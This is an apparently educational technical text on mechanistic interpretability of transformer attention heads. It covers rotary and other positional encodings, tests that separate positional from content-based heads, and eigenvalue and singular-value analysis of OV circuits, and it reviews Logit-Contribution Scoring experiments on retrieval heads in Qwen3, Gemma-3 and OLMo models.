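| Encoding | How position enters | Form of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute (GPT-2) | The model adds a trained vector for each position to the token embedding | Four separate terms |
| Sinusoidal | The model adds fixed sines and cosines to the embeddings, or only to the inputs of queries and keys | Four separate terms |
| Rotary (Llama 3) | The head rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position | A sum over frequencies, in which content and distance interact |

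Training on language seems to push learned position vectors to behave like rotations, although nothing forces them to. Song and Zhong found that the position parts of GPT-2's vectors form smooth curves, and that the ten lowest frequencies account for more than 99% of the structure in their similarities. When they trained a small model only to add numbers, the curves were jagged. The rotation explanation therefore fits GPT-2 approximately and may fail for models trained on other data.

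In a rotary encoding, each frequency acts on one pair of coordinates in the query and key. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, rewrite the score using the length and angle of each pair. If pair $c$ rotates by $\theta_c$ per token, the score is

$$s_{i,j} = \sum_c \lVert q_{i,c}\rVert\,\lVert k_{j,c}\rVert\,\cos\big((i-j)\theta_c - (\phi^k_{j,c} - \phi^q_{i,c})\big)$$

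where $\phi^q$ and $\phi^k$ are the angles of the query and key pairs before the rotation. Since the lengths and angles both come from the residual vectors, the content at the two positions can change which distance scores best. For a pair that turns one radian per token, increasing the key's angle by one radian moves the best distance one token further back. Unlike the four-term expansion, this formula contains no term that depends only on position.

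A pure previous-token head is still possible, but it requires all keys to have the same direction and the queries to differ from them by exactly one step of rotation. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi et al., 2024) proves that such a head can be made as sharp as desired, and that a head without any position encoding can't. If a text repeats one token, the keys in a head without position information are identical, so the head has to weight them equally.

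Barbero and colleagues also studied Gemma 7B, one of Google's open models. Its fastest rotary pair turns one radian per token and its slowest about 1/10,000. On average, the slow pairs had much longer queries and keys, so they could influence the scores most. Slow pairs suit content matching because even at a distance of 1,000 tokens, the slowest has turned by only 0.1 radians, which reduces the cosine of an aligned pair by 0.5%. Two heads in the first layer stood out for their use of the fastest pairs; one attended to the current token and the other to the previous one.

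*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* reports a similar division in Gemma 2 2B and four other models, except at the highest frequencies. Low frequencies were associated with content-based behavior and moderately high ones with positional behavior. The highest frequencies gave almost uniform attention, whereas Barbero and colleagues found them in sharply positional heads. Part of this difference may arise because the later study averaged attention over blocks of text. The fastest-rotating pair completes a turn in about six tokens, so averaging over even a short sentence could hide its effect.

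The same study provides causal evidence from one-layer models restricted to a single rotary frequency. Low-frequency models did poorly at returning the token at a given position, and high-frequency models did poorly at finding an item by its content. In a related one-head experiment, *AdaRoPE* (2026) finds that the useful frequencies also depend on how wide a stretch of text the head must attend to.

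The frequencies a head uses are useful evidence of whether position or content drives it, but they aren't conclusive. Barbero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B models without rotation in the slowest quarter of the pairs, and perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of prediction error) fell from 4.463 to 4.441. Removing rotation from the fastest quarter instead gave 4.459, so the model did about as well without rotation in the pairs that Gemma 7B's positional heads rely on. Presumably the remaining pairs can produce adequate positional patterns.

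The interaction between content and distance may hurt performance on some tasks. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues trained models to find a character in a string and then return the one a given number of places to its left or right. The standard rotary model reached 11% accuracy. A version in which the lengths depend only on content, and the angles only on position and a learned constant, reached 95%. The gain was much smaller on ordinary web text, where perplexity fell from 21.55 to 21.33 for models with 124 million parameters. This suggests that standard rotary heads are adequate for most of what ordinary text requires.

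Some models rotate only part of each query and key. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) splits the attention score in these models into a sum over rotated pairs and a sum over unrotated coordinates. The unrotated coordinates match content without regard to distance, but they can still carry positional information from earlier layers, so the split doesn't fully separate position from content. In the 114-million-parameter model of S and colleagues, 48 of each head's 64 query and key dimensions are unrotated. They describe the compressed vector behind the unrotated keys as free of position because a linear classifier did poorly at predicting from it which of 16 parts of a passage a token came from. But the classifier's accuracy in layer 12 was 21.7%, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

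### Replacing the tokens

We can also test what drives a head without knowing how the model encodes position. Run the model on a text, replace every token after the first with a random one, and run it again. A positional pattern stays the same, while a content-based pattern changes. If $A$ and $A'$ are the patterns before and after the replacement, the overlap in row $i$ is

$$\sum_{j \le i} \min(A_{i,j},\, A'_{i,j})$$

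which is 1 if the two rows are identical and 0 if they share no attention. Averaging over many replacements gives one number for the head.

We have to draw the new tokens independently at every position to break the repetition. If we instead replace each letter consistently, turning K R M Z K R M Z into B T F L B T F L, the repetition survives, so an induction head produces the same pattern as before and looks positional.

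Two other kinds of heads can pass the test without being positional in the sense used here. An induction head with no match may attend to the first token both before and after the replacement. Excluding the first token and rescaling the remaining weights helps with this case, if enough attention remains to measure. A head that spreads its attention evenly also has an overlap of 1, because neither position nor content affects it much.

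*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* proves a theorem that supports treating near-uniform attention as a separate case. Suppose we move a head's key vectors to new positions. If the score at each position barely changes, and each key vector also keeps nearly the same score wherever we move it, then all the scores in the row must be nearly equal. A head with focused attention therefore can't be both purely positional and purely content-based on the same input.

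The study's measure swaps blocks of text instead of replacing tokens, and scores how far the attention stays in place (positional) or moves with the blocks (symbolic). The study tested Gemma 2 2B on prompts that listed 256 people's favourite colours and then asked about one of them. Heads tended to be more positional in early layers and more symbolic in later ones. The balance also shifted with the queried person's place in the list, so a score from one prompt does not describe a head in general.

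We can also replace only some of the tokens. If we keep the destination token and change the others, a change in the pattern shows that source content matters. If we change only the destination token, we see whether the pattern depends on that token. This second test is easiest to interpret in the first layer, where replacing a token changes only the query and key at its position. In later layers, the new token may already have affected other positions through earlier heads.

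### Changing the repetition period

A better test for suspected induction heads is to vary the length of the repeated block, for example by comparing K R M Z K R M Z with K R M Z B T F K R M Z B T F. At the second K, an induction head attends to the first R in both sequences, which is three positions back in the shorter one and six in the longer one. A head that always attends three positions back attends to B in the longer sequence.

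| Type of head | Distance with period 4 | Distance with period 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 3 | 6 |
| Duplicate-token | 4 | 7 |
| Fixed "three back" | 3 | 3 |
| Previous-token | 1 | 1 |

If we plot the distance that receives the most attention against the period, induction and duplicate-token heads lie on lines with a slope of 1, one position apart. The fixed heads lie on horizontal lines.

Testing two periods may not be enough, because positional heads can have more than one peak. In an eight-token row, the single-frequency head above put 59% of its attention on the previous token and 40% on the token seven back. With a repeated block of eight tokens, an induction head should also attend seven back. This head would therefore get an induction score of about 0.38 at the first token of the second block, where the row has nine tokens. With a block of five, the target is four back, and the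 head would put almost no attention there. Testing several unrelated periods reveals such accidental matches, as does varying the amount of filler between two copies of a token pair.

The test can also reveal a head that matches tokens but prefers recent matches. If a seven-token block appears three times in a row, each token in the third copy has two possible induction targets, 6 and 13 positions back. A head gives both targets the same weight if distance has no effect on it and the two keys are otherwise alike. A head that consistently favours the nearer target is using position as well as content.

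*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* includes a task that requires this combination, in which the model must find the most recent of several items with the same symbol. The paper proves that, in a simplified one-layer model, neither a purely positional nor a purely symbolic head can solve it. One head with two rotary frequencies can solve it if a zero frequency matches the symbol and a slow one favours the more recent match. In the experiments, small models failed with one frequency but succeeded with a suitable pair.

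### Heads that mix position and content

Elhage and colleagues show a head in a one-layer model that attends to either the current token or the previous one. Position alone can produce this pattern. If $W_{QK}$ in the example above rotates by half a step, the score becomes $\cos(i-0.5-j)$, which is equally high for the current and previous tokens. With a scale of 10, each gets 50% of the attention.

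An average of 50% for each token could also come from a head that attends entirely to the present token in half of the rows and entirely to the previous token in the others. To distinguish the two cases, look at the ratio of the two weights in every row. Its logarithm equals the difference between the two scores:

$$\log \frac{A_{i,i-1}}{A_{i,i}} = s_{i,i-1} - s_{i,i}$$

The other tokens in the row cancel out. If the difference stays about the same when we replace the tokens, position determines the split. If it changes, position limits the choice to two places and content determines the split between them.

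Many local heads also attend more to certain tokens. Suppose that position contributes scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for tokens one to four places back, and that a comma adds 2 at any distance. A comma three places back then scores 3, the same as an ordinary token one place back. Replacing the comma with an ordinary token would remove the extra 2 but leave the higher scores for nearby tokens. For such a head, we would report both how attention falls with distance on random tokens and how much a comma adds at each distance, because a single label would leave out one of the two effects.

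Some local attention may be a by-product of smooth position vectors. Song and Zhong argue that when the positional part of the attention score is highest at the current token, it is also high at nearby tokens because their position vectors are similar. In more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, this part was highest at the current token for over 80% of positions. Content can still outweigh it, so these heads aren't necessarily positional overall.

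Barbero and colleagues found a head in Gemma 7B for which position and content are both necessary. The head attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the special token at the start of the text. Adding position and content scores can produce this behavior. Suppose that being the previous token adds 6 to a token's score, being an apostrophe also adds 6, and the start token scores 9. An apostrophe just before the destination then scores 12 and gets about 95% of the attention. An apostrophe further back, or any other previous token, scores only 6 and gets less than 5%. This head uses the fastest rotary frequencies, as purely positional heads do, but replacing the apostrophe removes its attention to the previous token.

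Induction heads look content-based because their scores compare tokens, but they rely on a positional head in an earlier layer. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes et al., 2023) describes this arrangement in a two-layer model. The first-layer head uses position vectors to attend to the previous token and writes a transformed copy of it into the residual stream. The second-layer head compares the current token with these copies. Its score requires no information about distance, but the match is useful only if the first head attended exactly one position back.

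What we see of an induction head therefore depends on the test. If we rearrange the key vectors at the input to the second layer, each vector keeps the copy of its old neighbour, so the head's attention moves with the vector, as it would for any content-based head. If we shuffle the original tokens instead, the first-layer head writes new copies, and the attention moves to whichever token now follows the match. With Song and Zhong's averages, the induction head's match also falls in the context part, because what the previous-token head writes varies from text to text. None of these methods reveals the positional step, which we can see only by examining the earlier head.

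## Reading what a head moves from its OV circuit

The tests so far concern where a head attends. In a small model, we can read what it writes from the weights, without running any text, by using the expanded OV matrix,

$$M = W_U W_O W_V W_E$$

which has a column for every source token and a row for every candidate next token. Each entry is the direct effect on one logit when the head gives all its attention to one source token, and the effect shrinks in proportion if that token gets less.

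### Reading one column

To see what a head does with "cat", take the column for "cat" and sort its entries. Here is an invented column for a vocabulary of five tokens:

| Next token | Raw entry | After subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| cats | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| dog | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| the | 1.0 | −1.5 |
| of | 0.5 | −2.0 |

As with attention scores, the softmax depends only on differences between entries, so we subtract the column's mean, 2.5. This shows that the head favours "cat" and, to a lesser extent, "cats" over "the" and "of", although the raw entries make it look as if it favours all five tokens. If the head gives "cat" half of its attention, it multiplies the odds of "cat" over "of" by $e^{0.5 \times 4.5}$, or about 9.5, whether or not we subtract the mean. Elhage and colleagues found many columns like this in one-layer models. In these columns, the attended token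 raises its own logit most and the logits of similar tokens somewhat less.

Even after we subtract the mean, a token with a positive entry can become less probable. For a small change in the logits, a token gains probability only if its entry is above the average entry, weighted by the model's current probabilities. If the model were already almost certain of "cat", that average would be close to the 2.5 entry for "cat", and "cats" would lose probability despite its entry of 1.0.

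An entry of zero can also mislead. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head may have no effect on some token because another head attends to the same source and already produces that effect. The column describes only what this head adds, and the source token may have a quite different effect in the model as a whole.

A real column has about 50,000 entries, so we normally list only the 10 or 20 highest and lowest. This is worth doing for several kinds of source token, such as names, verbs, punctuation marks and word fragments, because a head may copy names but do something else with verbs.

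### Preparing the weights

The formula for $M$ leaves out layer normalization, which takes place both before the head reads the residual stream and before the unembedding. With $P$ for the matrix that subtracts the mean, $s$ for the standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for the learned scale and shift, the head reads

$$\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,\frac{P x}{s} + \beta$$

All of the normalization except the division by $s$ is easy to fold into the weights. We replace $W_V$ with $W_V\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)P$, and replace $W_U$ in the same way, using $\gamma$ from the final normalization. The shift $\beta$ acts like a value bias, and we can leave both out of $M$.

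In the first layer, we can also handle the division exactly if the model doesn't add position vectors to the residual stream. The head then reads only token embeddings, so we can normalize each token's embedding once and use the results in place of $W_E$. Elhage and colleagues did this for their one-layer models. Normalizing also prevents tokens from dominating the list of largest entries just because their embedding vectors are long.

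The final normalization divides by a number that depends on everything in the residual stream at the destination. All the candidate tokens at that position share this divisor, so it changes the size of the entries in a column but not their order. To compare the size of a head's effect at two positions, we have to run the model and measure the divisor at each.

To subtract the mean from every column of $M$ at once, we can average the rows of $W_U$ and subtract the result from each row. We should do this before computing any summary measure. Suppose there are only two tokens and every entry of $M$ is 5. The head has no direct effect on the probabilities, but the eigenvalues of $M$ are 10 and 0, so the head would get a perfect score on the eigenvalue measure of copying described below. Subtracting the means first leaves a matrix of zeros, which correctly shows no direct effect.

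### Avoiding the 50,000-square matrix

At four bytes per entry, the full matrix would take up 10 gigabytes, but we rarely need to compute it. A head with 64 dimensions lets us write $M$ as a product $AB$, where

$$A = W_U W_O \qquad B = W_V W_E$$

$A$ is 50,000 by 64 and $B$ is 64 by 50,000, so each has only 3.2 million entries. A column of $M$ is $A$ multiplied by one column of $B$. A single entry of $M$ is the dot product of a row of $A$ and a column of $B$, each with 64 numbers.

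The same factors make it easy to find the eigenvalues. An eigenvector of $M$ is a nonzero vector $v$ that $M$ only rescales, so that $Mv = \lambda v$, and the number $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. If $ABv = \lambda v$ and $\lambda$ is not zero, multiplying both sides by $B$ gives

$$BA(Bv) = \lambda (Bv)$$

so $\lambda$ is also an eigenvalue of $BA$, which is only 64 by 64. The argument works in reverse too, so $AB$ and $BA$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues. All the others, of which $M$ has at least 49,936, are zero. If we want an eigenvector of $M$ as well, we take the corresponding eigenvector of $BA$ and multiply it by $A$.

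Finding all the eigenvalues of a matrix takes time roughly proportional to the cube of its width, so this shortcut reduces the work by a factor of several hundred million. Elhage and colleagues say the choice of algorithm often determines whether the calculation is painfully slow on a GPU or instantaneous on a CPU.

The shortcut does not work for every property of a matrix. If $A$ is a column with entries 1 and 1, and $B$ is a row with entries 1 and −1, then $AB$ has two rows of (1, −1), while $BA$ is the single number 0. Both have only zero eigenvalues, but the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is 2 for $AB$ and 0 for $BA$. Elhage and colleagues mistakenly used the shortcut for this norm in their software when they measured how strongly heads in one layer read from heads in the layer before. As a result, one of their published diagrams left out some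 connections between heads, and they later added a corrected version.

### Four measures of copying

A head copies when it raises the logit of the token it attends to, but this can be true in several slightly different senses, so Elhage and colleagues couldn't settle on a single definition.

The most direct measure of copying is the diagonal of $M$, which contains each token's effect on its own logit. We can average these entries or count how many are positive. But a token might raise its own logit by 1 and the logits of many other tokens by 5, in which case copying would hardly be the head's main effect.

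We can correct for this by measuring how often a token raises its own logit more than any other. In a looser version, the token only has to be among the $k$ tokens whose logits it raises most, since a head may favour the same word with a capital letter or a space in front. But both versions miss a head that copies something more general than a token. In models slightly larger than their one- and two-layer examples, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose the right pronouns and verb forms. Such a head might respond to "queen" by raising the logits of "she" and "her" more than that of "queen".

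Eigenvalues can capture this kind of copying. An eigenvector of $M$ assigns a number to each token in the vocabulary, and if its eigenvalue is positive, that combination of tokens raises the logits of the same combination. For example, an eigenvector might have positive entries for female words and negative entries for male ones. Broadly speaking, words in either group then raise the logits of their own group and lower those of the other. The eigenvalue score summarizes all of the eigenvalues:

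$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

The eigenvalue score is 1 if all the nonzero eigenvalues are positive and −1 if they are all negative. Any complex eigenvalues come in pairs $a + bi$ and $a - bi$. Their imaginary parts cancel, so each pair adds $2a$ to the numerator and $2\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ to the denominator, which pulls the score towards zero. A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones, so its score should be close to zero. Elhage and colleagues found approximately this distribution in the OV circuits of models with random initial weights. By this score, 10 of the 12 heads in one of their trained one-layer models were copying heads, which agreed with their own reading of the weights.

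The fourth measure uses the head's behavior instead of its weights. Olsson and colleagues ran their models on sequences of 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common tokens in the vocabulary. They multiplied the head's output by the unembedding to get its direct effect on each logit, subtracted the mean, and set the negative values to zero. They then compared how much the head raised the logit of the attended token with how much it raised the logits of all the tokens in the sequence, and rescaled the result to run from −1 to 1. (The published description gives the ratio a range of 0 to 0.5 before rescaling. An ordinary share would run from 0 to 1, so anyone who reproduces this score needs to check the denominator.)

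When computing this behavioral score, Olsson and colleagues forgot to put a start token at the beginning of the random sequences. They noticed that, as a result, some heads that match prefixes on real text got unusually low copying scores. The score also sets negative values to zero, so it can't distinguish a head that lowers the attended token's logit from one that leaves it below average for some other reason.

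Olsson and colleagues report that the behavioral copying score correlates well with the eigenvalue score in small attention-only models. This is good evidence for both measures, because the eigenvalue score uses only the weights, while the behavioral score uses the head's actual output, which also depends on where the head attends. The researchers relied on behavior to define induction heads in larger models, where MLPs complicate any calculation from the weights. The agreement in small models supports using the behavioral score in larger ones, but it doesn't show that the two measures would still agree there.

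### A perfect score without copying

Elhage and colleagues warn that a matrix can have positive eigenvalues even if some tokens lower their own logits. The table below gives an example with two tokens. The first row of $M$ contains the effects on the first token's logit, and the second row contains the effects on the second token's.

| Head | Rows of $M$ | Diagonal | Tokens that raise themselves most | Eigenvalues | Score |
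|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies both tokens | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 1, 1 | 2 of 2 | 0, 2 | 1 |
| Always favours the second | (−1, −3) and (1, 3) | −1, 3 | 1 of 2 | 0, 2 | 1 |
| Suppresses both tokens | (−1, 1) and (1, −1) | −1, −1 | 0 of 2 | 0, −2 | −1 |

The head in the middle row raises the second token's logit whichever token it attends to. When it attends to the first token, it lowers that token's logit by 1. Nobody would call this copying, but the head has the same eigenvalues as the first head and gets a perfect score.

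The problem is that its eigenvectors are not perpendicular. They are (−1, 1), with eigenvalue 2, and (3, −1), with eigenvalue 0. The first token is the vector (1, 0), which is half of the first eigenvector plus half of the second. The head doubles the first part and discards the second, which leaves (−1, 1). The result has a negative first entry because the first token contains a positive amount of an eigenvector whose first entry is negative. If the eigenvectors were perpendicular, each diagonal entry would be a sum of the eigenvalues multiplied by squares, so it could be negative only if an eigenvalue were negative.

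A positive score does show that tokens raise their own logits on average over the vocabulary, because the eigenvalues of any square matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries. In the middle row of the table, both sums are 2 and the average effect of a token on itself is 1, even though one of the two effects is negative. The average also counts every token in the vocabulary equally, so a head could get a positive score because of tokens that rarely occur. Weighting the diagonal entries by how often each token occurs would reveal this.

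The score is less informative when the matrix has few nonzero eigenvalues. A matrix with only one always scores 1 or −1 if that eigenvalue is real, as in all three rows of the table. A head with 64 dimensions can have up to 64 nonzero eigenvalues, and if nearly all of them are positive, chance is an unlikely explanation. But one large eigenvalue can outweigh many small ones. If one eigenvalue is 100 and the other 63 are negative and add up to −5, the score is still 95/105, or 0.90. Plotting the eigenvalues and checking the diagonal is therefore better than relying on the score alone.

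### Heads that turn one set of tokens into another

Eigenvalues are useful for detecting copying because they compare a combination of tokens with itself. They are much less useful for a head that attends to one kind of token and raises the logits of another. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) gives the example of a head that attends to "Paris" and helps the model produce "France".

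Suppose that attending to "Paris" adds 3 to the logit of "France" and subtracts 3 from that of "Japan", that attending to "Tokyo" does the reverse, and that the head has no other effects. Applying $M$ twice then gives zero, because the head turns cities into countries but does nothing with countries. All the eigenvalues of $M$ are therefore zero, and the eigenvalue score is zero divided by zero. In a real model, the eigenvalues would differ slightly from zero, and the score would depend on these accidental differences.

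Singular value decomposition doesn't require the input and output to match. It writes the matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$M = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^T$$

Each $v_k$ is a combination of source tokens, each $u_k$ is a combination of output logits, and the singular value $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the connection between them. The $v_k$ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the $u_k$. The head in the example has only one part, with a singular value of 6. Its input vector has equal and opposite entries for "Paris" and "Tokyo", and its output vector has equal and opposite entries for "France" and "Japan".

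To read a part of a real head, we list the tokens with the most positive and most negative entries in $v_k$ (the input list) and in $u_k$ (the output list). Attending to a token on the positive side of the input list raises the logits of tokens on the positive side of the output list and lowers those on the negative side. Attending to a token on the negative side does the opposite. The signs are arbitrary, since flipping them in both vectors leaves the matrix unchanged.

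We can do this calculation, too, without building $M$. We use QR decompositions to write $A$ as $Q_A R_A$ and the transpose of $B$ as $Q_B R_B$, where the columns of each $Q$ are perpendicular and have length 1, and each $R$ is 64 by 64. $M$ has the same nonzero singular values as the small matrix $R_A R_B^T$. Multiplying the small matrix's output singular vectors by $Q_A$ and its input singular vectors by $Q_B$ gives the corresponding singular vectors of $M$.

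The decomposition also gives a stricter test of copying. If a head copies, each pair $u_k$ and $v_k$ should point in nearly the same direction. The sum of the diagonal of $M$ equals the sum of $\sigma_k\,(u_k \cdot v_k)$, so we can divide it by the sum of the singular values instead of the sum of the absolute eigenvalues. The result is still 1 for the head that copies both tokens. For the head that always favours the second token, it is 2 divided by 4.47, or 0.45, because that head's input and output vectors are 63 degrees apart. The Paris head gets 0.

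Singular vectors can be hard to interpret, however, because they have to be perpendicular even if the categories a head uses aren't. If two singular values are nearly equal, the decomposition can also mix the corresponding components, so that one list contains both cities and verbs. Elhage and colleagues thought some matrix decomposition would probably summarize these large matrices well, but they didn't claim to know which. A note added to their article in 2023 mentions work by Millidge and colleagues on whether singular vectors of a model's weights correspond to interpretable features.

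### Suppression and deletion

If most of the eigenvalues of $M$ are negative, the tokens the head attends to lower their own logits on average. Gema and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by McDougall and colleagues on copy-suppression heads, whose OV circuits counteract direct token copying.

A negative score has the same problem as a positive one. Reversing all the signs in the middle row of the table gives a head with a score of −1 whose first token raises its own logit. So before calling a head a suppression head, we should check that most of the diagonal entries are negative, including those for the tokens the head attends to.

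Negative eigenvalues can also be a sign that a head deletes information from the residual stream. The relevant eigenvalues are those of $W_O W_V$, without the embedding or unembedding, because a head deletes a direction by reading it from the stream and writing it back with a minus sign. Suppose the current token's residual stream contains a vector $v$ that is an eigenvector of $W_O W_V$ with eigenvalue −2. If the head gives that token half of its attention, it adds $-v$ for that token, which removes $v$ completely. With only 10% of its attention there, it would remove a fifth of $v$.

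Elhage and colleagues saw hints of deletion in heads that have large negative eigenvalues in $W_O W_V$ and attend mainly to the current token, as we would expect of heads that clear space in the stream. They add that such heads may delete information in some situations but not in others. The attention pattern helps to distinguish these situations because a head writes only to the current position. It can remove information from that position when it attends there, but when it attends to an earlier token, it leaves the stream at the earlier position unchanged.

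### Heads that write for later heads

$M$ describes the direct path from a head to the logits. A head in an early layer may instead write something that only a later head or MLP uses. For example, a previous-token head can supply an induction head with information about the preceding token. Multiplying such a head's output by the unembedding still ranks the tokens, but the top ones may have nothing in common.

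This can happen because the residual stream has room for information that the unembedding hardly reads. Elhage and colleagues found that the embedding and unembedding vectors of their larger models were both concentrated in a relatively small part of the stream, with some dimensions important to both and others to only one. Layers can use the remaining dimensions to pass information to each other. For example, Adam Scherlis reported that in his two-layer models, the previous-token head copied information into a new part of the stream, and the induction head's QK circuit translated it back into the usual token embedding.

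If a head writes only to dimensions where $W_U$ is zero, then $M$ is exactly zero, even though the head may be essential to the model. In practice, the overlap between the head's output and the dimensions $W_U$ uses is small but not zero, so the sorted lists contain weak effects that were under little pressure during training to be meaningful. If the head's output vector is large but the entries in $M$ are very small, $M$ may not show the head's main effect.

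We can fix this by replacing the unembedding with the weights of whatever component reads the head's output. For an MLP, Elhage and colleagues use the matrix $W_I W_O W_V W_E$, where $W_I$ contains the input weights of the MLP's neurons. Each column describes how attending to a given token would raise or lower each neuron's value before the nonlinearity. For a later head, we would use its query, key or value weights, depending on which we think reads the information.

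A similar problem arises at the input, because multiplying by $W_E$ covers only part of what a head in the second layer or above receives. One solution is to run the model on a text and use the real residual vector at each source position. We can then calculate what the head moved in that text, but the result doesn't apply to every text.

### Same pattern, different output

Gema and colleagues apply this approach to long documents. If $\alpha_j$ is the attention that a head gives to position $j$, $v_j$ the value vector there, and $u_y$ the row of the unembedding for the correct answer $y$, the head's direct contribution from position $j$ is

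$$\phi_j = \alpha_j\, u_y^T W_O v_j$$

For a first-layer head that reads only token embeddings, this is the attention weight times one entry of $M$, ignoring normalization. In later layers, it also includes whatever earlier layers added to the source position.

In their illustration, a model has to answer "Yuki" using a passage that mentions the Eiffel Tower. One head gives "Eiffel Tower" 30% of its attention but writes nothing in the direction of "Yuki", so it contributes about zero to the logit of "Yuki". Another head gives "Eiffel Tower" only 8% of its attention but adds 1.3 to that logit. A method that ranks heads by attention would rank the first head higher, although only the second directly helps with the answer.

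Gema and colleagues argue that a score based only on attention can't distinguish two heads that have the same pattern but different OV circuits. They prove this for scores that add up attention on relevant positions, but the reasoning applies to any score computed only from the attention pattern and the tokens, including the previous-token and induction scores. Two heads with the same pattern on the same tokens must get the same score.

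We can construct such a pair by taking an induction head and reversing the sign of every entry in $W_O$. The output matrix comes after the softmax, so the head's attention pattern on a given input stays the same, as does its prefix-matching score. But the head now lowers the logits that it used to raise. Value-weighted attention doesn't distinguish the two heads either, because reversing a vector doesn't change its length.

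The argument is certain as a matter of logic, but it leaves open how often attention-based scores choose the wrong heads in trained models. To find out, Gema and colleagues developed Logit-Contribution Scoring, which compares contributions from the passage containing the answer with those from the rest of the document. If the passage has $n$ of the $N$ tokens, the score for one answer token is

$$\sum_{j \in \text{passage}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin \text{passage}} \phi_j$$

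The fraction scales the second sum to the length of the passage. In the paper's invented example, a passage of 12 tokens in a document of 3,000 contributes 4.7 to the answer's logit. The rest of the document contributes 58.3 in total, but only 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the head scores about 4.5. The final score is the average over all answer tokens in documents where the model answered correctly.

The test documents came from NoLiMa, a benchmark whose questions share few or no words with the passages that answer them, so a model can't find the answer by matching words alone. The six models came from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families and had 8 to 32 billion parameters. Gema and colleagues ranked the heads on one set of documents, then disabled the highest-ranked heads and measured how much the models' answers on 800 other documents overlapped with the correct answers.

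In Qwen3-8B, disabling the 50 heads ranked highest by the new method reduced answer quality from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling 50 heads chosen by the method of Wu and colleagues (2025), which checks whether a head's most attended token lies in the passage and matches the token the model produces, reduced it only to 0.292. Disabling random heads never reduced it below 0.358. Disabling the heads chosen by the new method also reduced answer quality to nearly zero in four of the other five models, and to 0.077 in Qwen3-32B.

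The experiment disabled a head by replacing its query with an average one, so that its attention no longer depended on the current token's query, and left its value and output weights unchanged. It therefore tests whether the model depends on these heads attending to the right places, although the heads were chosen partly for their OV circuits.

This comparison with Wu and colleagues' method overstates the importance of the OV circuit, because the two methods also differ in other ways. A fairer control uses the formula above but replaces $\phi_j$ with the attention weight $\alpha_j$. Here the results are mixed:

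| Model | Which ranking found the more damaging heads |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Logit contribution (0.000 against 0.148 with 50 heads disabled) |
| Qwen3-32B | Logit contribution (0.077 against 0.346 with 50 heads disabled) |
| Gemma-3-12B | Logit contribution |
| Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B | About equal |
| Gemma-3-27B | Attention only (0.118 against 0.369 with 20 heads disabled) |

Gema and colleagues conclude that including the OV circuit makes the ranking more reliable across models, and the table supports this more modest claim. In some models, attention to the right passage already predicted well which heads mattered. This is consistent with the equal-pattern argument, because trained heads that attend to the answer may usually also write something useful.

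The method may be circular, because it picks heads that raise the logit of the correct answer, and disabling those heads is bound to reduce it. To address this, Gema and colleagues disabled the 50 heads with the most negative scores, and answer quality stayed close to its original level. They interpret these as heads that support the answer mainly from outside the passage. But their analysis shows that a head can also get a negative score by attending to the passage and suppressing the answer. We wouldn't expect removing such a head to make the answers worse, so this control is less convincing unless we know how many heads of each kind it included.

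Disabling the chosen heads left arithmetic and recall of memorized facts close to normal, which suggests that the heads aren't just generally useful to the model. In Qwen3-8B, disabling them cut accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which requires tracking objects through a long story. The advantage over Wu and colleagues' method was less consistent on these tasks. Logit-Contribution Scoring found the heads that reduced accuracy most when disabled in six of the 12 combinations of model and task. Disabling the heads also reduced performance on literal retrieval in five of the six models, so they aren't specific to indirect questions.

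The score measures only direct effects on the logits, which is also the main weakness of $M$. A later head may amplify or cancel what an earlier one wrote, and an MLP may turn it into something that supports the answer. Gema and colleagues tried to correct for some of this with a tuned lens, a linear map trained to predict the model's final output from the residual stream at each layer. In Gemma-3-27B, the lens revealed two heads in layer 11 that the direct score had missed. But a linear map can't account for what the MLPs do.

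Gema and colleagues also tested heads one at a time in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B by running the model without the relevant passage and restoring a single head's activity from a normal run. This method includes indirect effects. Its top ten heads shared only two with the top ten from Logit-Contribution Scoring in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B. In Gemma-3-12B, the direct score also picked out several heads in the first layer that had little effect on their own. They couldn't tell whether the direct score was wrong about these heads or whether other heads had compensated for them. They therefore recommend treating the top-ranked heads as collectively important, without assuming that each one is important by itself.

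## Which heads one-layer models learn

Attention patterns and OV circuits describe everything a one-layer attention-only model computes except the direct path, which runs from the embedding to the unembedding without passing through a head.

### From layers to skip-trigrams

The model embeds the tokens, adds the heads' outputs to the residual stream, and unembeds the result. As before, the part to the left of $\otimes$ acts across positions and the part to the right acts on each vector. With $\mathrm{Id}$ for a step that changes nothing, the whole model is

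$$T = (\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U)\Big(\mathrm{Id} + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_O^h W_V^h\Big)(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_E)$$

Elhage and colleagues multiply out the brackets, just as $a(1+b)c$ becomes $ac + abc$. The result is the sum already given for fixed attention patterns, which consists of the direct path $W_U W_E$ and a term $A^h \otimes W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E$ for each head.

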